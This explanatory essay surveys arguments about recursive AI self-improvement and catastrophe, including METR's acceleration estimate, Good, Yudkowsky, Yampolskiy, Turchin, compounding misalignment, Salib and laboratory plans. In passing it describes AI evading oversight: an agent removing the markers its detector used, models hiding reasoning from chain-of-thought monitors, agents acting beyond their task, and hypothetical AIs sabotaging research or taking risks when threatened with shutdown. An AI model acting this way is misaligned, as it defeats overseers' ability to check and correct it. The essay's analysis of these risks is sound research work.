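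METR then examined internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5. It estimated that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably comes from AI's help with the research. This is the strongest evidence so far that AI is accelerating its own development on a large scale.

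It still leaves r unknown. If AI doubles the pace of research once, and the pace then stays constant, progress continues at twice the old speed, as in the r = 1 column but with a larger first gain. Acceleration would require further increases in pace. METR also had no otherwise identical company that kept Anthropic's old models to compare against, so it had to estimate AI's share of the speed-up from other evidence. Readers can't check most of that estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

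Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which is met if the company observes or expects such a speed-up. On November 10, Anthropic stated in an amended S-1, a filing for investors, that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

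## The case that such systems could cause a catastrophe, and the replies

If AI speeds up its own development, people have less time to find a bad update before the next one arrives. Most of the bad updates described so far did little damage, such as lowering a benchmark score or giving away refunds in a simulated job. For one to lead to a catastrophe, the system would have to become powerful enough to do great harm, and the fault would have to go uncorrected until then. The oldest arguments are about systems gaining that much power, and a more recent argument is that faults would last and even grow.

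### Good's intelligence explosion

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. With a step that he left implicit, his argument runs as follows:

1. People will design the first ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine will be better at it than people are.
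3. It can therefore design a better machine than people did, which means one better than itself.
4. That machine can design a still better one, and so on, which leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought human survival depended on building such a machine early, so he didn't mean the term mainly as a warning. The machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The argument that it would cause a catastrophe needs a further premise, that the machine won't be docile. People usually support this premise with Omohundro's point that a capable system has a reason to protect its goals, whatever they are.

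The argument's weak point is that each system might improve on the last by a smaller amount, and shrinking gains can level off. The missing assumption is what the philosopher David Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in a system's intelligence brings a matching increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) describes how self-improvement could go using k, a number from nuclear physics. In a reactor, k is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. In self-improvement, it is the further improvement that one unit of improvement leads to, much like r in the model of shrinking and growing gains. If k is below 1, the process dies out. If k is slightly above 1, the process speeds up gradually, as the world economy has done, and if k is well above 1, it speeds up explosively.

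Delays matter as much as k does. The first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in 1942, had a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes. Output grew that slowly because 0.6% of the neutrons arrived late, and the prompt neutrons alone gave a k of only 0.9946. If they had given 1.0006, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that intelligence behaves like uranium, but delays would slow an AI's improvement too. With the same k, an AI that has to wait for new chip factories would improve far more slowly than one that only has to rewrite its software.

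One argument that self-improvement would soon slow down is that many problems need exponentially more computing for each further gain. If every extra point of ability takes ten times as much work as the last, an AI that does a thousand times as much research gains only three points. Yudkowsky replies that human evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He admits that this is oversimplified, and evolution may also be a poor guide to engineering.

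Good's conclusion thus depends on returns not diminishing too steeply. If each AI generation were a better researcher than the last and had more computing power, but the gains still kept shrinking, that would count against his conclusion. The acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic does not settle whether returns diminish that steeply.

### Seed AI and trained networks

Yudkowsky's seed AI is a program built to become intelligent by rewriting itself. Suppose its designers ask it for a better way to store and retrieve memories. Because the program has a memory of its own, it can install the result and do better on the next task. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* attributes to Yudkowsky the relevant definition, which requires the system's capacity to improve to grow, not just its performance.

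The argument assumes that the AI understands its own code, that a more intelligent AI is a better programmer, and that each rewrite takes little time. If all three assumptions hold, the AI could go from modest ability to far beyond human ability before people could react. Yudkowsky holds that whether this would be good or bad depends entirely on the AI's goals.

Language models fit these assumptions badly. Their weights contain no separate memory routine that a model could find and replace. A company usually has to train a new model to get a more capable one, which takes a lot of time and computing power. The objection relies on nobody, including the model, understanding much about its weights. It would be weaker if a model edited its own weights directly and got the results it predicted, or if a training method needed so little computing power that it could produce a better successor in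 an afternoon.

The objection makes a very fast intelligence explosion less likely, but it does much less to weaken Good's argument. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" and expected machines to create its successors. This doesn't require a machine to understand its own circuitry. Human researchers can't read a network's weights either, yet they have trained better networks for years. An AI could do the same, and it can already edit the harness around a model.

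### Yampolskiy's types and limits

*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* separates three things that people call self-improvement. Self-modification changes a program's code without improving it, as when a computer virus disguises itself. Ordinary self-improvement tunes a program for its task and soon runs into diminishing returns. Recursive self-improvement repeatedly replaces the program's methods with fundamentally better ones. Yampolskiy calls it direct if the system makes all the changes and indirect if people or other systems take part. By that standard, a company whose models help its staff build the next model is an indirect case.

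When Yampolskiy wrote this in 2015, no working example of recursive self-improvement existed, and he collected reasons why there might never be one. They include these:

- Some problems leave no room for improvement. A program that plays checkers perfectly can't learn to play better, and other problems have no general solution at any level of intelligence.
- Every change trades a gain in some areas for a loss in others, which Yampolskiy calls the "multidimensionality of optimization". If the old version is better at chess and the new one at poker, it is unclear which to keep.
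- A system may be too complex to understand itself, as a squirrel can't understand a squirrel's brain. Improvement could make this worse by adding complexity faster than understanding. Yampolskiy names this the Munchausen obstacle, after the fictional baron who pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair.
- The ability to design software may not go along with any other ability that people care about, a possibility that Chalmers raised.
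- Errors that don't reduce performance are hard to detect, so they can pass from one generation to the next and build on one another.

He also cites a mathematical limit from Matthew Mahoney. If a program improves itself without any outside input, "start with version 1 and run it until version n" is a complete description of version n. Writing down n takes about log₂ n bits, so the millionth version contains only about 20 bits more information than the first. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, reports a related result by Hector Zenil that a self-training language model can't improve without limit unless it keeps receiving outside information or can also build symbolic models. The survey concludes that "recursively self-improving" and "unboundedly self-improving" are different claims.

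These limits are real but may not prevent a catastrophe. A system can gain ability without gaining information in Mahoney's sense, as AlphaZero did when it became superhuman at chess using the rules and a lot of computing. AI companies also constantly supply outside information through experiments and users. And a limit on intelligence could lie far above the human level, as Yampolskiy himself points out. In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), a reply to the computer scientist Toby Walsh's doubts, he leans toward expecting the singularity but does not treat it as certain. He thinks the debate will end only when someone finds an insurmountable obstacle or builds a system that improves itself in this way.

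The trade-offs have the most experimental support, since the studies of forgetting found that training and harness edits both damaged old abilities. But trade-offs would stop progress only if the losses matched the gains, and newer language models have mostly been better than their predecessors at many things at once.

The accumulation of errors is listed as a limit on self-improvement, but it could also make a system dangerous. If each update has a 2% chance of introducing a fault that no test detects, the chance of at least one such fault after 100 updates is about 87%. Yampolskiy expects that enough of these faults could make the system malfunction, misjudge its successors or break down completely. A system that breaks down is no threat, but a missing safeguard or a bias in the evaluator need not lower any task score, so a system could carry such faults while becoming more capable.

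### Turchin's levels and the risks of changing oneself

Alexey Turchin, who studies global risks, argues that an AI could become dangerous without recursion. He lists about thirty kinds of improvement on six levels: hardware, learning, code, goals, the number of copies, and outside resources such as money. Each kind soon runs into diminishing returns, but the gains could multiply. If each of the thirty only doubled the system's ability, together they would increase it by a factor of 2³⁰, or about a billion.

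That figure is very sensitive to its inputs, which Turchin describes as guesses. If each kind of improvement added 20% instead, the total would be about 240. If different kinds solved the same problems, the gains wouldn't multiply at all. There is a little evidence that gains can multiply. Wei and colleagues' repair agent gained slightly more from a new harness and new weights together than multiplying the two separate gains would predict. However, that result covers only two kinds of improvement on one benchmark, while Turchin's figure combines thirty.

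Turchin also considers what a system risks by changing itself. It can crash if it edits code while running it, and if it edits a copy instead, it creates a second AI. It then has to make sure that this "child" is more capable, free of serious bugs and loyal to the same goals, while it can still switch the child off. A much more capable child takes less testing to recognize but is harder to control, while a small advantage takes a great deal of testing to detect. Turchin reports that showing a chess program to be 1% better takes more than 10,000 games, because 5,050 wins to 4,950 losses would be only one standard deviation from an even result.

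An AI might therefore decide that a large change isn't worth the risk. Suppose it has a 30% chance of reaching its goal as it is. Extensive self-improvement would raise this to 50% if the AI survived the process, but it has only a 50% chance of surviving. Its overall chance of success would then be 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, so it should stay as it is. Turchin expects such a system to prefer small, safe changes unless a rival or the threat of a shutdown leaves it short of time. If he is right, threatening a self-improving system could make it take greater risks.

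Researchers bear most of these risks in the loops they run today. Software outside the agent starts each new version, archives the old one and decides which to keep, so a crash causes the agent no loss that it could take into account. About half of the agents the Darwin Gödel Machine produced on SWE-bench could no longer edit code, and the search continued from the others. Turchin's prediction would be wrong if agents that controlled their own updates made drastic changes even when they were under no pressure to.

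### Misalignment that compounds

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark published in June 2026, states the argument that connects ordinary faulty updates with catastrophe. If models build their successors, today's rare cases of misalignment could compound, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them". Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

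1. Current models sometimes act against their developers' intentions.
2. A model that builds its successor can pass on some of this behavior, or make it worse.
3. AI produces new work faster than people can check it.
4. More capable models are harder to check.

The conclusion is that misalignment could grow from one generation to the next and go unnoticed until the systems are too powerful to correct.

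Experiments on inherited flaws suggest that one model could pass misalignment on to another, at least if the two are closely related. Human review has also become a bottleneck. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged. In the second quarter of that year, the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this figure overstates the gain in productivity. If reviewers have no more time than before, each line gets about an eighth of the attention.

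Automated review helps but has the weaknesses of any model that checks its own kind of work. Anthropic examined the bugs behind past incidents on its website and found that a Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of them. This is useful because skilled engineers had missed these bugs, but the reviewer would still have missed about two-thirds of them.

OpenAI's chief scientist supplies evidence that checking gets harder. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, writes that the company's main bet has been to monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it answers. OpenAI avoids training on this text so that a model has no direct incentive to hide anything in it. Pachocki says the method is becoming less reliable because models now mix their reasoning with messages that developers have to supervise, are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and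 can do more without written reasoning. He warns that progress in alignment may not sufficiently outpace progress in intelligence, though he doesn't argue that errors compound over generations.

None of this makes growth inevitable, because checks also remove misalignment. A simple model shows what matters. Let a be the factor by which each generation multiplies the misalignment it inherits, and c the share that checks then remove. From one generation to the next, misalignment changes by the factor

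a(1 − c)

Suppose that a is 1.2. If checks remove 25% of the misalignment, the factor is 0.9, and inherited misalignment shrinks. If they remove only 10%, the factor is 1.08, and inherited misalignment is almost five times as large after 20 generations. Checks must remove more than one-sixth for it to shrink. Each generation may also add new misalignment. The total then levels off at ten times the amount added per generation if the factor is 0.9, but keeps growing if the factor is above 1.

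The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured a or c for a real series of models. But the mathematical model shows why speed matters. If the next generation arrives before reviewers have finished, c falls, and a process that was under control can get out of control even if the models' character doesn't change. It also shows that review restrains the process only if the company waits for it.

The hopeful reply is that better models could help with alignment faster than they make it harder. Anthropic describes an experiment in which Claude agents worked on getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best, using about $18,000 of computing, while two human researchers had closed about 23%. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly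 to full-scale models. Pachocki also reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, so alignment has not simply worsened from one model to the next.

The compounding argument would be much weaker if several generations built mainly by AI showed steady or falling misalignment on tests that none of them had influenced. Anthropic acknowledges that such tests may not be available in time, and that people might be unable to tell whether misalignment is compounding.

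### Would an AI want a better successor?

Peter Salib, a law professor, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that if people should fear a more capable AI with different goals, so should the AI that is about to build it. He uses "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-seeking system would act and makes no claim about feelings.

His example is an AI that people train to make paper clips. In training, it earned its rewards by bending metal, so it learned to value bending metal instead of making paper clips. It now trains a more capable successor with the same reward. The successor finds that casting metal makes more clips, and learns to value casting. The successor is better at earning the reward, but it is a rival to the first AI because it will use up all the metal that the first AI wants to bend. The first AI can't avoid this by copying its own goal into the successor, because the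 goal is spread over weights that it can't interpret.

Whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, understanding the risk, and aligning a successor. In three of the six possible orders, the AI can align successors before it understands the risk, so it never has a reason to stop. Salib considers these unlikely, because solving alignment seems to require understanding what could go wrong. If alignment turned out to be that easy, people would probably solve it too. In the order he finds most likely, AI understands the risk first, learns to improve itself next, and solves alignment last. He therefore predicts that progress will pause at roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

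An AI that refused could still lose out to one that didn't, so Salib adds that AIs might cooperate better than people do, for instance by showing one another their code. They might also sabotage human research to stop people from building a superior model. The argument is therefore less comforting than its title suggests, because an AI that corrupts data and plants bugs in laboratories is already out of control.

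Salib's argument assumes that it is difficult for an AI to pass its goals to a successor. It also assumes that the AI has goals of its own, foresees the threat to them and can decline to help. A footnote excludes tool-like systems that people use to improve AI, and most of the loops described so far are closer to those systems.

Events since 2024 have not supported Salib's prediction. He notes that GPT-4 could already explain why one AI might threaten another. According to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), by September 2026 Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's research and development on its models, under human supervision. Models can therefore understand the argument and still help build their successors. The best defense of his argument is that these models don't yet have the stable goals it assumes. The evidence against it would be clearer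 if a capable agent with such goals kept improving itself without being able to align the result.

### People in the loop, and parts that stay fixed

Weston and Foerster, two researchers at Meta, accept that autonomous self-improvement is dangerous and propose "co-improvement" instead. Developers would train AI specifically to do research with people, from choosing problems to analyzing errors, and measure this skill with dedicated benchmarks. They argue that this should be faster and safer than leaving people out, because AI can't yet fully improve itself and may be misaligned, and because people and AI are good at different things.

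Anthropic's data give some support to the claim about different strengths. The company collected 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what to do next. A separate Claude, acting as judge, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's in 64% of cases. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's next move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A researcher and a model working together would do better than either alone if they could tell the two kinds of moment apart.

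Weston and Foerster's claim that teams of people and AI would make faster progress than automated loops is harder to defend if human review is already a bottleneck. Automated loops that outperformed such teams on the same budget would refute it. Their claim that these teams would be safer would fail if the people in them ended up approving work they couldn't assess. Weston and Foerster also expect success to produce a superintelligence that can improve itself, so their proposal gives people more chances to steer the process but doesn't remove the danger from the system it eventually produces.

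An older approach limits what the system may change. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) describes a system that starts from a small amount of human-written code and keeps adding to and replacing its own parts as it learns. A prototype learned to hold a spoken and visual dialogue by watching people do so. The system never rewrites the part that manages its motivations, because changing that part could let it escape its designers' constraints.

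Keeping part of a system fixed addresses the danger that it will change its own goals or evaluator, but this assumes that designers can isolate the part to protect. In a language model, nobody knows which weights would have to stay fixed. The protected part also has to be right from the start. In Nivel and colleagues' design, outsiders can only give the system instructions, which it weighs against what it knows, so a mistake in the fixed motivations could be hard to correct. A system might also keep its motivations intact but get around them by misreading its situation, which would mean that the boundary between the fixed and changeable parts was in the wrong place. Agent 114 did something close to this when it removed the markers its detector depended on.

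Jeff Clune, who worked on both the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents, and his colleagues take a more practical view. They continue to build self-modifying agents, but run them in sandboxes with time limits, record every change and have people oversee the process. This approach works only if the agents are too weak to escape and people can find faults in the records. It has worked in their experiments so far, and people know what agent 114 did because of the records. It would fail with agents that could break out, and Pachocki writes that models are becoming superhuman at breaking into and out of computer systems. In an incident involving the company Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents refrained from manipulating people but took other actions outside their task.

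### What the laboratories say they will do

Some of the strongest warnings come from the companies closest to building such systems. Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that an AI has a better than 60% chance of fully training its successor by the end of 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, as ABC News reports, though it adds that rapid recursive self-improvement isn't necessarily something to pursue. In March, Elon Musk said of xAI's Grok models that people were "gradually getting less and less in the loop".

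Outside experts disagree about the plan. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called it "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out that people have for years used each generation of models to write code for the next, with small improvements and no great creative leaps. This shows that some forms of recursion are harmless, but it is weaker evidence about a loop in which people no longer check the results.

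Anthropic describes three futures: progress stalls, AI does most of the research while people set the direction, or AI builds its successors by itself. It thinks development is probably heading for the second. It would like the world to have the option of slowing down, and expects that it would pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Pachocki writes that OpenAI will hold off on further scaling on its own if necessary, and that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer.

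Both companies nevertheless keep working toward automated research. Pachocki argues that it is the only way to stay at the frontier, and that people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend against dangerous AI. The second argument assumes that alignment will keep up with capability, and Pachocki calls for caution because this is difficult. The argument would look weak if each new model created dangers faster than it helped to contain them. The case for slowing down would be weaker if independent tests showed alignment improving faster than capability over several generations.

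The argument from competition depends on whether rivals can verify that the others have paused. Anthropic notes that a single company could pause immediately, but that this would mainly change who leads. An agreement would require several companies in several countries to accept the same conditions, and a way to detect cheating. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a developer that secretly continued could take the lead.
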